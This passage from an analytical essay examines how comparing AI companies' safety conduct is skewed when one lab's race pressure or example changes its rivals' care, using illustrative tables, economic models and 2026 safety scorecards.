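| 40 percent | 64 | 35 | 29 | 14 | −7.75 |
| All of it | 55 | 35 | 20 | 5 | −10 |

With 40 percent matching, the observed gap is 29 points instead of 35 because the lab has become less careful. The rivals are as careless as before, so the total effect is worse, but an observer might take the smaller gap as a sign that the rivals had improved. With full matching, the gap is 20 points, the same as if the lab had never influenced anyone. The comparison then shows no effect from the race, even though every company is 15 points less careful.

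The net bias is 15 points in all three rows because matching lowers the observed gap and the clean gap equally. But an observer who assumed the lab's own care hadn't changed would still put the clean gap at 20 points, and so would estimate a bias of only 9 points with 40 percent matching and zero with full matching.

The rivals may react in turn. Suppose they match half of any drop in the lab's care. After the lab drops by 6 points, they drop by 3, then the lab drops by another 1.2, and so on. Each round is a fifth the size of the one before, so the lab settles at 62.5 and the rivals at 31.25. The total effect is then about −10.9, so two companies that each follow the other only partway can do considerably more damage than the original race.

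Matching can also raise standards. In the earlier example with a norm effect of 25 points, the rivals score 75 and the lab 70. If the lab matched their better safeguards, its score would rise to 75. The total effect would increase from 23.75 to 25, but an observer would see no difference between the lab and its rivals.

### The reflection problem

When companies respond to one another, it becomes hard to tell who influenced whom. The economist Charles Manski named this the reflection problem in 1993. He compared it to watching a person and their reflection in a mirror move together. Someone who didn't understand mirrors couldn't tell from the movements alone which was moving the other. A shared cause can also make companies change together.

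Suppose the lab's care falls from 70 to 60 and its rivals' from 50 to 40. The gap stays at 20 points. The table lists three possible explanations, again assuming the lab does a quarter of the work.

| What happened | Rivals' care without the lab (R0) | Net bias | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab became less careful and its rivals followed | 50 | +10 | −5 |
| The rivals became less careful and the lab followed | 40 | 0 | +5 |
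| Investors put the same pressure on everyone | 40 | 0 | +5 |

Perfect measurements of every company's care would be the same in all three rows, even though the lab has made the industry less careful in the first row and more careful in the other two. The lab may have caused the change even when its rivals move first, as the launch of ChatGPT suggests.

Researchers could learn more from an event that affected only one company. If a court forced OpenAI to test its models longer and Anthropic then did the same, the change at Anthropic would be fairly good evidence that it had followed OpenAI. Accidents are less useful, because Anthropic could learn directly from the Hugging Face break-in without imitating OpenAI's response.

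### Who led on internal risk assessments

One recent case suggests that Anthropic has followed OpenAI. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), an article in Chinese, reports that Amodei points out in a footnote to his November essay that OpenAI began assessing the risks of internal training and deployment in the summer of 2026. In the same essay, Amodei asks Congress to require all frontier developers to assess risks before each training run and before they use a model internally.

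But Anthropic may have influenced OpenAI before that. Version 3.0, released in February, already committed Anthropic to publishing risk reports that covered some models it used only internally. Williams and Freund wrote at the time that no other frontier company reported on internal models in such a structured way. OpenAI could have adopted this idea and extended it to training before Anthropic adopted the extension. Both companies could also have realized independently that a model can be dangerous before its release, particularly once it helps with AI research. Amodei's credit to OpenAI is good evidence that OpenAI started assessing training runs first, but weaker evidence that Anthropic got the idea from OpenAI.

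Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards may create more cases like this. InfoQ reports that on November 18 OpenAI published an account of its safety reviews, which describes a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a manager's decision. If Anthropic has nothing as good and could build an equivalent at similar cost, its policy commits it to make a significant effort to do so. If it announced such a system next year, outsiders would need to know when and why its engineers had started work to tell whether Anthropic was following OpenAI.

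## Which kinds of conduct show which bias

A lab can lead its rivals to publish more safety documents and to rush their releases. Comparing the companies' documents would then understate the lab's care, while comparing their release schedules would exaggerate it. The net bias depends on which conduct an observer looks at.

The race effect should be large where caution takes time, staff or computing power that a company could use to get ahead, and the norm effect should be large where a practice takes few resources and outsiders can see it. Publishing a safety policy takes few resources and is public, while testing a finished model for another month takes many and is mostly private. The table applies this reasoning to six kinds of conduct.

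| Conduct | Likely stronger effect | Likely net bias | What outsiders can see | Support for the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release pace and spending | Race | Flatters the lab | Release dates and total spending | Some evidence on pace, little on care |
| Length of testing | Race | Flatters the lab | Very little | Prediction only |
| Internal use of models | Race, at least until 2026 | Flatters the lab | Very little | Prediction only |
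| Security | Race, but weakly | Flatters the lab slightly | Almost nothing | Prediction only |
| Frameworks and model reports | Norm | Understates the lab | Nearly everything on paper | Good evidence of spread, weaker evidence of the lab's role |
| Support for regulation | Norm | Understates the lab | Public positions, but not private lobbying | Some evidence, with other possible causes |

### Conduct that slows a company down

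A company that delays a release gives its competitors time to catch up, so few will wait just because another company did. The ChatGPT launch is good evidence that a rival sped up because of Anthropic, but weak evidence that the rival became less careful. Spending is also ambiguous, because companies announce how much they will spend on data centers but rarely how much on safety, and a rival that doubles both budgets hasn't become less careful.

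Companies' testing can differ in which tests they run and how long they spend on them. Rivals can copy a list of tests from a published model report, but the report seldom includes how many weeks the tests took. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits OpenAI with a broader set of tests than Anthropic's. It also notes OpenAI's statement that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A company can therefore look thorough from its list of tests even if its staff were using the model before the tests ended. Nobody has published figures on how long tests took at several companies over several years, so the claim that racing shortens them remains a prediction.

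The race effect should be especially strong for internal use, because a company benefits as soon as its own researchers can use a new model, and outsiders can't object to something they don't know about. OpenAI was the only one of the nine companies in the index to disclose how its external tests relate to internal use. Internal use is starting to become less secret. California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover it, Google DeepMind has added it to its own framework, and Anthropic and OpenAI have begun assessing its risks. If internal use becomes as visible as public releases, the norm effect may eventually become stronger than the race effect.

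Strong security is expensive and slows researchers down, but companies have a selfish reason to pay for it, since a thief could use or sell a stolen model. Rivals' basic security should therefore depend less on what the lab does. Protection against foreign governments costs much more, and much of the benefit goes to the public, so competition probably matters most at this level. In February 2025 Google DeepMind recommended very strong security across the industry for models that could automate AI research, but didn't promise to adopt it alone. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what companies invest in protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because companies rarely disclose it.

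### Conduct that rivals can copy cheaply

Frontier safety frameworks provide the best evidence of a norm effect, but a lab's example can also lower standards. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates only partly support this claim, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI had made their safeguards depend on competitors' before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. But if they copied Anthropic's earlier clause about competitors, the norm effect on frameworks is smaller than the spread of frameworks suggests.

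Some companies' good documents may also owe little to Anthropic. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) disclose that their organization, the French nonprofit SaferAI, helped write the framework of the Abu Dhabi company G42. SaferAI's help may explain why G42's framework is one of the fullest.

Supporting regulation should put a company at less of a disadvantage than acting alone, because a law also applies to its competitors. And when one large developer endorses a bill, others find it harder to argue that the bill would ruin them. But a rival might suspect that the lab favors rules that suit its own practices, and so oppose them more strongly.

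The index covers evidence up to June 3, 2026. Its reviewers credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement on policy. They criticized OpenAI for opposing SB 53, for backtracking on Illinois legislation within a month, and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fund. OpenAI later moved towards Anthropic's position, which fits the norm effect, but the Hugging Face break-in may also explain the move.

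### What the scorecards measure

The index covers 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert decided how much each indicator counted within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight.

In SaferAI's narrower rating, Stelling and her co-authors scored only the text of twelve companies' frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, analysis, treatment, and governance. Vague promises such as "we may consider" earn fewer points than firm ones.

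| Company | Safety index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Framework rating, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% |

The two scorecards rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments, while the index also counts things such as safety research, where Google DeepMind does better. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is also much smaller in the framework rating, at only one percentage point. We would expect this if OpenAI had learned from Anthropic's framework, but OpenAI could also have written a good one without Anthropic's help. The framework rating covers an older version of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the pause commitment.

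#### Documents and pace

The framework rating is based entirely on documents. Two of the index's six domains, safety frameworks and information sharing, depend mostly on what companies publish, sign or say, and together they make up a third of the overall score. Information sharing includes whether a company signed the Seoul commitments and answered the institute's survey. Other domains also use documents, such as whistleblowing policies and the model reports that describe safety tests.

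None of the 37 indicators measures release pace or spending. Haste can still affect a grade indirectly, if it causes a safety incident or if a reviewer takes it into account. Several reviewers remarked that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves itself. But a rival that cut its testing from eight weeks to two could keep its grade as long as its report listed the same tests.

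If the predictions in the first table are right, leaving out pace makes the index more likely to understate Anthropic's care than to exaggerate it. Anthropic still leads OpenAI in the two document-heavy domains, where one might expect the norm effect to have nearly closed the gap. With the letter grades converted to numbers, its lead averages 0.5 points in those domains and about 0.4 in the other four. Its lead in documents might have been larger if its rivals had copied nothing, so these figures don't measure the size of the norm effect.

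A company's documents and conduct can diverge widely, as xAI's did. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model report, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Grok 4 also exceeded cyberattack thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and xAI omitted those thresholds from the final version, published in August. Yet xAI's score for identifying risks rose from 5 percent in July, in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), to 22 percent in SaferAI's December rating. Some of the increase may come from changes in scoring, since Meta's score on the same dimension fell from 33 to 23 percent.

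A scorecard can also favor the lab if its standards come from the lab's own practices. If Anthropic persuades people that a careful company publishes a certain kind of document, a scorecard that gives points for that document will reward Anthropic for what it already does. SaferAI partly avoids this by taking its criteria from older industries. Mistral, the French developer that came last in the index, made a related complaint, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. It said the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. Mistral has an obvious interest in saying so, and the objection wouldn't excuse its failure to publish a safety framework.

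### How weights decide the sign

Suppose a scorecard combines a score for documents with a score for pace, where a higher pace score means a more cautious schedule. The lab scores 70 on both, and its rivals would have scored 50 on both without the lab's influence. That influence has raised their document score by 10 points, to 60, and lowered their pace score by 15 points, to 35.

If documents have weight p and pace has weight 1 − p, the net bias is:

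net bias = 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p

The bias is zero when p = 0.6. Scorecards that give documents less weight than this overrate the lab, and those that give them more weight underrate it.

| Weight on documents (p) | Observed gap | Clean gap | Net bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 20 | +15 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 20 | +5 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

At p = 0.6, the scorecard measures the overall gap correctly, but it understates the lab's lead in documents by 10 points and overstates its lead in pace by 15.

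More generally, if the lab worsens its rivals' pace score by a and improves their documents score by n, the bias disappears when the weight on documents is p = a / (a + n). With a = 5 and n = 10, that weight would be one third instead of 0.6. Weighting documents and pace equally would then make the lab look 2.5 points worse relative to its rivals, instead of 2.5 points better as in the original example. Nobody knows a or n for Anthropic, so nobody can choose weights that remove the bias. The weights should reflect how much each kind of conduct matters for safety anyway. Two experts could choose different weights for good reasons and get opposite biases from the same facts.

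The choice of weights also matters in actual ratings. In SaferAI's rating, OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic on identifying risks (32 percent to 26) and analyzing them (28 to 21), while Anthropic scores higher on treating them (41 to 38) and on governance (49 to 35). Governance counts for a quarter of the total. If it counted for less than about 19 percent, with the rest divided equally among the other three dimensions, OpenAI would come first. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's index is much less sensitive to weights, because OpenAI leads only in risk assessment, and its lead there is small enough that both companies get a C+.

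### What relative grading rewards

Both scorecards grade companies against an absolute standard. The institute tells its reviewers not to base grades on how the companies rank, and SaferAI compares frameworks with the practices of high-risk industries. Anthropic ranks first but still does badly by those standards. It would look much better under a relative standard, since its framework scores nearly twice the median of 18 percent.

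The choice of standard can change a company's score substantially. An earlier scorecard, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, measured companies against a list of best practices for AI developers. Anthropic scored 82 percent and Amazon 58 percent. SaferAI gave them 34 and 18 percent, mostly because its test was harder.

Relative standards remain attractive because absolute ones are hard to set. GovAI points out that a model's absolute risk is difficult to quantify, since catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, but that comparing two models can still be informative.

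Economists have studied the same choice in the workplace. Suppose an employer can see a salesperson's sales but not how hard she works. Low sales might mean that she is lazy or that the economy is weak. In 1982 Bengt Holmström showed that comparing her with colleagues helps, because a recession hurts everyone's sales and so cancels out. If no such shared factor affected their sales, the comparison would only add the colleagues' luck to her evaluation. Comparing AI developers likewise removes the effect of investor pressure that affects them all equally.

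The method fails if the salesperson affects her colleagues' sales. Let her sales be a + c and a colleague's be b + c, where c is the effect of the economy, so the difference is a − b. If she also raises the colleague's sales by k, the difference falls to a − b − k, and the employer penalizes her for helping. If she takes the colleague's customers, k is negative and her evaluation improves. In a comparison of AI developers, k is the spillover.

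Edward Lazear's 1989 paper on pay examined workers competing for a promotion, who can improve their chances by working harder or by sabotaging each other. A bigger prize encourages both, so Lazear concluded that firms should keep pay differences smaller when workers can harm their colleagues.

The next table shows the relative grade, here the observed gap, for a hypothetical lab that scores 70 and does a quarter of frontier work. Without the lab, its rivals would score 50.

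| What happens | Lab's care | Rivals' care | Relative grade | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 50 | 20 | +5 |
| The lab improves its own care | 80 | 50 | 30 | +7.5 |
| Rivals copy the lab's practices | 70 | 60 | 10 | +12.5 |
| Rivals cut corners to catch the lab | 70 | 40 | 30 | −2.5 |

On a relative measure, the lab gets the same grade for becoming more careful as for making its rivals careless, and it gets its worst grade when it does the most good. These results come from the measure and would hold even if the lab had tried to stop its rivals from cutting corners, so they are not evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI wants its competitors to behave badly.

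An absolute grade avoids this bias as long as people read each company's grade separately. The lab scores 70 whether its rivals copy its safety practices or neglect safety. But news reports usually lead with the ranking, which can hide a decline. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, came fifth in the 2026 index although its grade had fallen from D to D−, while xAI dropped from fourth to seventh.

Absolute grades also help observers see which company has changed. Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.54 points in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and by 0.36 in the December edition. Anthropic's score rose slightly, from 2.64 to 2.67, while OpenAI's rose from 2.10 to 2.31, so the lead shrank because OpenAI improved. If OpenAI was following Anthropic's example, Anthropic's influence helped reduce its own lead. By July 2026 both scores had barely moved, and the lead was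 0.38.

Even an absolute grade may depend on what other companies do, because reviewers must decide what counts as good. The index praises Anthropic for "relatively strong transparency" and a "comparatively established safety framework", which suggests that some reviewers had its competitors in mind. If the lab's influence both improves its rivals' conduct and raises reviewers' expectations, the same conduct will earn the lab a lower grade than before. Anthropic's nearly constant score could therefore mean that its care hasn't changed, or that it has improved about as fast as reviewers' expectations have risen.

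## Whether the net bias can be signed

A comparison with rivals overstates the lab's care if the race effect, A, is larger than the norm effect, N, and understates it if N is larger. Nobody has measured either effect for any AI developer, so anyone who claims to know the sign of the net bias is arguing from incentives and a few well-documented episodes.

### The case that comparisons flatter the lab

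The precautions that competition threatens most are expensive ones, such as long tests and delayed releases. If these also do the most for safety, a lab could lead a dozen companies to publish safety frameworks and still make them less careful overall.

OpenAI's behavior fits this argument. In 2022 a rumor about Anthropic's chatbot led OpenAI to bring a launch forward by months. In 2026 Altman promised to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators, and two months later OpenAI announced limited pilots. OpenAI seems to have reacted more fully to the threat of a rival product than to a good example. But these are only two cases, and nobody has shown that the earlier launch reduced testing.

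Zarkesh suggests that Anthropic's distrust may also have made its rivals less careful. He believes its hawkish views of its competitors and of China have hampered cooperation between companies and between countries. If companies have missed agreements that would have let all of them slow down, that loss should be subtracted from the norm effect. Zarkesh contrasts Anthropic's distrust with OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures without any assurance that competitors would do the same.

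The main reply is that the rivals would have raced anyway. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, argued this in a July 2025 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and says he isn't a neutral party. He thinks too many AI companies don't want to slow down, because their leaders don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He expects that if Anthropic withdrew, those leaders would be delighted to have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. AI progress would slow a little, since fewer people would be working on it, but competitors would pick up the investment and much of the talent.

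If Karnofsky is right, A is small. But Wiblin had asked whether the other companies might also take fewer risks under less pressure, and Karnofsky answered mostly about the speed of progress. Companies that care only about winning may also ignore Anthropic's example, which would make N small too.

Karnofsky's description of the industry may also be out of date. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis welcomed Amodei's September call to slow down. If they meant it, some of Anthropic's rivals would like to go slower but feel they can't while others continue, and competition from Anthropic could matter a great deal. If they didn't mean it, Karnofsky's description stands, but their statements are poor evidence that Anthropic has changed anyone's mind. A supporter of Anthropic therefore can't easily use these statements to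 argue that N is large while holding that A is small.

There are reasons to doubt the statements. *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) cites experts and former government evaluators who said the two companies seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Both were preparing to sell shares, and the midterm elections were weeks away. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that the company had acted as well, by pausing training of its most advanced models, though OpenAI's own accidents had given it good reason to do so.

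### The case that comparisons understate it

A single lab may add little to the race, because a race among five companies goes on if one of them leaves. But it may make a large difference to the industry's standards, particularly if its practices become law, because a practice can't spread unless someone introduces it.

Karnofsky explains this influence much as Amodei does, but stresses that a frontier company can make precautions cheap enough for competitors to adopt. He adds that competitors who want to match the lab's reputation may develop their own precautions. Researchers who look only for copies of Anthropic's practices would miss these and underestimate N.

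Karnofsky compares the strategy to farm animal welfare campaigns that Open Philanthropy funded. Campaigners asked grocers and fast-food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, and once a few had agreed, others quickly followed. He says this worked because the change was cheap, and estimates that companies have kept perhaps half of these promises, or somewhat more. If AI companies kept half of theirs, the norm effect would be much smaller than their documents suggest.

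The comparison is also awkward for Anthropic because the campaigners raised standards from outside the egg industry, without adding to the competition within it. Karnofsky could reply that somebody has to find out which precautions an AI company can take and stay competitive, and that this is easier from inside one. That is plausible for technical safeguards, whose burden on a company depends on how they affect a working product, but less so for published commitments, which an outside group can draft.

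The larger difficulty is showing that nobody else would have introduced the practices. METR had the idea of safety frameworks before Anthropic adopted one. In July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay, Hassabis proposed an industry body to test frontier models before release, and Musk suggested that competitors review each other's models, so their support for Amodei in September doesn't show that he changed their views.

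### The case against a general answer

The sign may differ between rivals, between years and between kinds of conduct. For example, it probably differs between safety documents and release schedules. Mealli and Viviens warn that researchers can't safely assume the direction of spillovers that work through a whole market, and this applies here too. On present evidence, the view that the sign may vary is the most defensible of the three positions.

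Even when we can't tell the direction of the bias, taking the observed gap at face value assumes that A and N are equal, which is a much stronger claim than either side makes. We may still be able to tell the direction for narrower comparisons. For example, a comparison of how carefully Anthropic and OpenAI launched their first chatbots is probably biased in Anthropic's favor, if hurrying led OpenAI to do even slightly less testing.

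### Leading and accelerating

The race effect and the norm effect may be hard to separate because both depend on how far ahead the lab is. Amodei acknowledges this tension between raising others' standards and speeding up the field. He argued more strongly for leading in an October reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces. He said he had learned repeatedly that the forces behind the Race to the Top are "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier.

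Let x be the lab's lead, where 0 is a lab too far behind to worry anyone and 1 is a clear leader. If both effects grow in proportion to the lead, a bigger lead increases the size of the net bias but can't change its sign. For example, if A = 14x and N = 10x, the net bias is 4x.

By Amodei's own account, however, some of the norm effect remains when the lab is behind. Suppose, then, that N = 4 + 6x, while A is still 14x. These numbers are only an illustration, and no data lie behind them. The net bias becomes:

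net bias = 14x − (4 + 6x) = 8x − 4

The table adds two assumptions: the lab is 20 points more careful than its rivals would have been without it, and it does a quarter of all frontier work.

| Lead (x) | Race effect (A) | Norm effect (N) | Observed gap | Net bias | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 | −4 | +8 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 18 | −2 | +6.5 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 | 20 | 0 | +5 |
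| 0.75 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 22 | +2 | +3.5 |
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 24 | +4 | +2 |

The comparison understates the lab's care when x is below 0.5 and overstates it when x is above 0.5. As the lab moves ahead, it looks better in the comparison but does less good. A lab at the back would probably do less than a quarter of the work, which would reduce its total effect. But even with a tenth of the work, its total effect would be +5.6, compared with +2 for the leader.

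Zarkesh's history of Anthropic's strategy describes the company moving up this scale. He writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. If the illustration were accurate, comparisons would have understated Anthropic's care in its early years and would overstate it now.

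#### Setting norms from second place

Some people at Anthropic apparently see little value in being second. Calvin's complaints include the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled that better, and he contradicts the comment in a footnote.

The norm effect of safety frameworks, the practice that spread furthest, seems to depend little on a lab being in the lead. Anthropic published the first framework when it had no model better than GPT-4, and it used an idea from METR, which doesn't sell models.

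Practices that require a large sacrifice may be different. If a company that is behind delays a release, it may just look slow. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. Amodei could present this as a sacrifice because Anthropic was ahead and, in words Tech Trenches quotes, had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A leader's delay is a more convincing demonstration, but it makes a rival more careful only if the rival then delays something too.

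The race effect may not disappear when the lab is behind, either. Anthropic had no product on the market when OpenAI hurried to launch ChatGPT. If A were 6 + 8x instead of 14x, the net bias would be 2 + 2x, which favors the lab at every point on the scale. The sign changes only if the lab's example has the larger effect when the lab is behind and its competition has the larger effect when it is ahead.

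### What bounds can establish

Researchers who can't measure A and N may still be able to bound them. Suppose the observed gap is 20 points and the evidence shows that A is between 0 and 20 and N between 0 and 10. The spillover, N − A, is then between −20 and +10, and the clean gap, which is 20 plus the spillover, is between 0 and 30. If the lab does a quarter of frontier work, the total effect is 5 plus the spillover, or between −15 and +15.

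The lab is therefore at least as careful as its rivals would have been without it, but its effect on the industry could be good or bad. The first conclusion depends on the limit for A, because the clean gap could be −5 if A could be as high as 25.

| What the evidence shows | Net bias | Clean gap | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at most 20, N at most 10 | −10 to +20 | 0 to 30 | −15 to +15 |
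| The same, and N at least 5 | −10 to +15 | 5 to 30 | −10 to +15 |
| A at most 10, N at most 10 | −10 to +10 | 10 to 30 | −5 to +15 |
| A at most 10, N between 5 and 10 | −10 to +5 | 15 to 30 | 0 to +15 |

None of these rows settles the sign of the net bias, but in the last row the lab has certainly not made the industry less careful. The total effect is easier to sign here because it includes the lab's own extra care, which can offset some harm. If the observed gap is 20 points, the total effect is positive as long as A exceeds N by less than 5, and the clean gap is positive as long as A exceeds N by less than 20. The claim that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals would have been can therefore hold despite a much larger error about the race effect than the claim that it has improved the industry.

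If both effects grow with the lab's lead, some combinations in these ranges become unlikely, such as a very large race effect with no norm effect. Suppose A = 20x and N = 10x, with x unknown. The clean gap then lies between 10 and 20, and the total effect between −5 and +5. The range for the total effect is a third as wide as before, and the net bias can't be negative. But the extra precision comes entirely from assuming that the two effects are proportional, and the history of safety frameworks gives some reason to doubt that.

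Mealli and Viviens describe another way to find limits, which uses only one group. Researchers measure how much that group changed after a policy began, and assume that without the policy it would have changed by at most some amount k in either direction. If New Jersey's higher minimum wage played no part in the job losses in Pennsylvania's restaurants, employment there would have fallen by roughly 10 percent in less than a year anyway.

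Suppose a rival's care falls from 50 to 40 after the lab enters the market, and researchers assume it would have moved by no more than 5 points without the lab. On that assumption, the lab lowered the rival's care by between 5 and 15 points. The sign would be in doubt only if the rival's care might have fallen by 10 points or more without the lab. For AI developers, researchers would have to allow for a large movement, since accidents, new laws and share sales can each change a company's care within months. They would also need to measure from a date before the rival began to react, and OpenAI began to react before Anthropic had released anything.

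### Which period and which rival

The net bias in a comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI could have changed sign between December 2022, when OpenAI had just rushed out ChatGPT, and a year or so later, when it had just published a safety framework. It could have changed sign again since then.

The two effects may also last for different lengths of time. Suppose a surprising release causes a race effect of 12 points that halves every year, while a norm effect starts at 2 points and grows by 2 points a year. The net bias is +10 points in the first year, +2 in the second and −3 in the third. Another surprising release would restart the race effect.

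A lab's message can also change. Sharma reports that Amodei saw little sense in 2023 proposals to slow AI development, because models weren't yet capable enough to do much harm on their own. Any norm effect from his advocacy of a slower pace is therefore recent, and the scorecards from July 2026 and earlier can't include it.

Of Anthropic's rivals, OpenAI probably feels both effects most strongly, because it competes with Anthropic for the same researchers and business customers. Chinese developers are less exposed. Zarkesh accuses Anthropic of accelerating China through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation makes Chinese companies faster without necessarily making them less careful. Few people who join Anthropic are likely to have turned down a Chinese company, so recruiting puts little pressure on those companies to adopt Anthropic's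 practices.

A comparison with a Chinese developer might therefore be less distorted by Anthropic's influence than one with OpenAI, but it would also be less informative about Anthropic, because Chinese companies work under different laws and have less access to advanced chips. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so the technology is fairly similar despite these differences. In general, Anthropic has most influenced the rivals that are most like it.

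### Average or least careful rival

The sign of the net bias can also depend on whether danger comes from the whole industry or mainly from its least careful member. Suppose two rivals do equal amounts of work and would have scored 60 and 40 without the lab. The first copies the lab's methods and rises to 72, while the second cuts corners to keep up and falls to 34. The lab scores 70 and does a quarter of frontier work.

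| | Average rival | Least careful rival |
|---|---|---|
| Care without the lab | 50 | 40 |
| Care today | 53 | 34 |
| Observed gap | 17 | 36 |
| Clean gap | 20 | 30 |
| Net bias | −3 | +6 |

The lab looks less careful than it should when compared with the average rival, but more careful than it should when compared with the worst one. It has raised the industry's average care by 7.25 points but lowered the care of the least careful company by 6. Whether the lab's existence is a good thing therefore depends on whether the average matters or only the weakest company does.

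Karnofsky gives a reason to care about the average. He says safety measures could help even if only some companies adopt them, because the side with 90 percent of the resources has usually won in the past, and careful companies could use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones. This works only if the careful companies notice the danger in time and can stop it. They might manage that if a rogue AI slowly gathered money and computing power. They would have much less chance if a careless company's model helped someone release an engineered virus, because defenders would need months to make and distribute a vaccine.

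His argument that careless companies would take over Anthropic's talent and investment also affects the average. The calculation above assumes the two rivals would have split the lab's work equally. If all of it had gone to the less careful one, the industry's average without the lab would have been 47.5 instead of 50, and the lab's total effect would be +9.75. The lab would still have lowered the worst company's care by 6 points, but it would also have kept that company from doing a quarter more of the world's frontier work.

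### Evidence that would narrow the range

#### Dated internal decisions

The most useful evidence about the race effect would be a rival's plans from before and after it learned of a product from the lab. If OpenAI's records from early November 2022 listed six weeks of tests for its chatbot and it carried out only two weeks of them, the difference would show how much testing it skipped in its hurry. If the records listed no tests that it later dropped, the episode would be much weaker evidence of a race effect.

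Companies sometimes leave such dates in public documents. Tech Trenches points out that the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26 already mentioned a pretraining delay of "more than a month", and that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic had therefore decided on a delay at least five weeks before it announced one, and before the midterm results and OpenAI's November proposals. The decision can't have been a response to either, but Anthropic could still have made it in expectation of an election or a share sale.

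To judge the norm effect, researchers would need to know who suggested what in private. The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* reports that OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on September 15, three days after Amodei's essay, that the company had been discussing AI safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. His remark weakens the inference from Altman's same-day promise on embedded evaluators, because the companies may already have discussed the idea. If Anthropic raised it in those talks, Anthropic did influence its rivals, but before the essay. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind raised it, Amodei's essay deserves less credit. Notes from the meetings could show who raised it.

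#### Reactions to unexpected releases

An unexpected release is better evidence than one rivals had months to prepare for. Researchers could compare the planned and actual lengths of the model tests a rival was already running on the day of the release. They would need several such releases, since one shortened test could have other causes.

Researchers could also compare how OpenAI reacts to releases from different companies. It declared its "code red" after a success by Google. If OpenAI shortens its tests by the same amount whichever competitor surprises it, Anthropic is one source of pressure among several, and many of the other surprises would remain without it. If OpenAI reacts more to Anthropic than to Google, Karnofsky's claim that the rivals would race anyway becomes harder to defend.

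#### What happens when competition eases

Anthropic's pretraining delay offers a small test of Karnofsky's prediction. UA.News reports that the company will extend the delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by then. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the time to test their own models for longer, competition from Anthropic had probably been keeping them from doing so. If they use it to get ahead, Karnofsky's description of them looks more accurate.

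Finding no change would be harder to interpret. Six weeks may be too short for a company to revise its plans, and rivals may expect Anthropic to catch up quickly. Amodei has also asked Congress to regulate all frontier developers, so a rival might test more to influence the law or prepare for it.

If competition eased, researchers could also see how durable the norm effect is. A rival may have adopted a practice because it was losing recruits to Anthropic. If it keeps the practice after it starts winning those recruits back, its managers have probably come to value it for its own sake, unless a law now requires it. If it drops the practice, the norm effect was real but lasted only as long as Anthropic was an attractive alternative. In that case, researchers who measured N while Anthropic was popular would overestimate how much of it would remain if the company lost its appeal.
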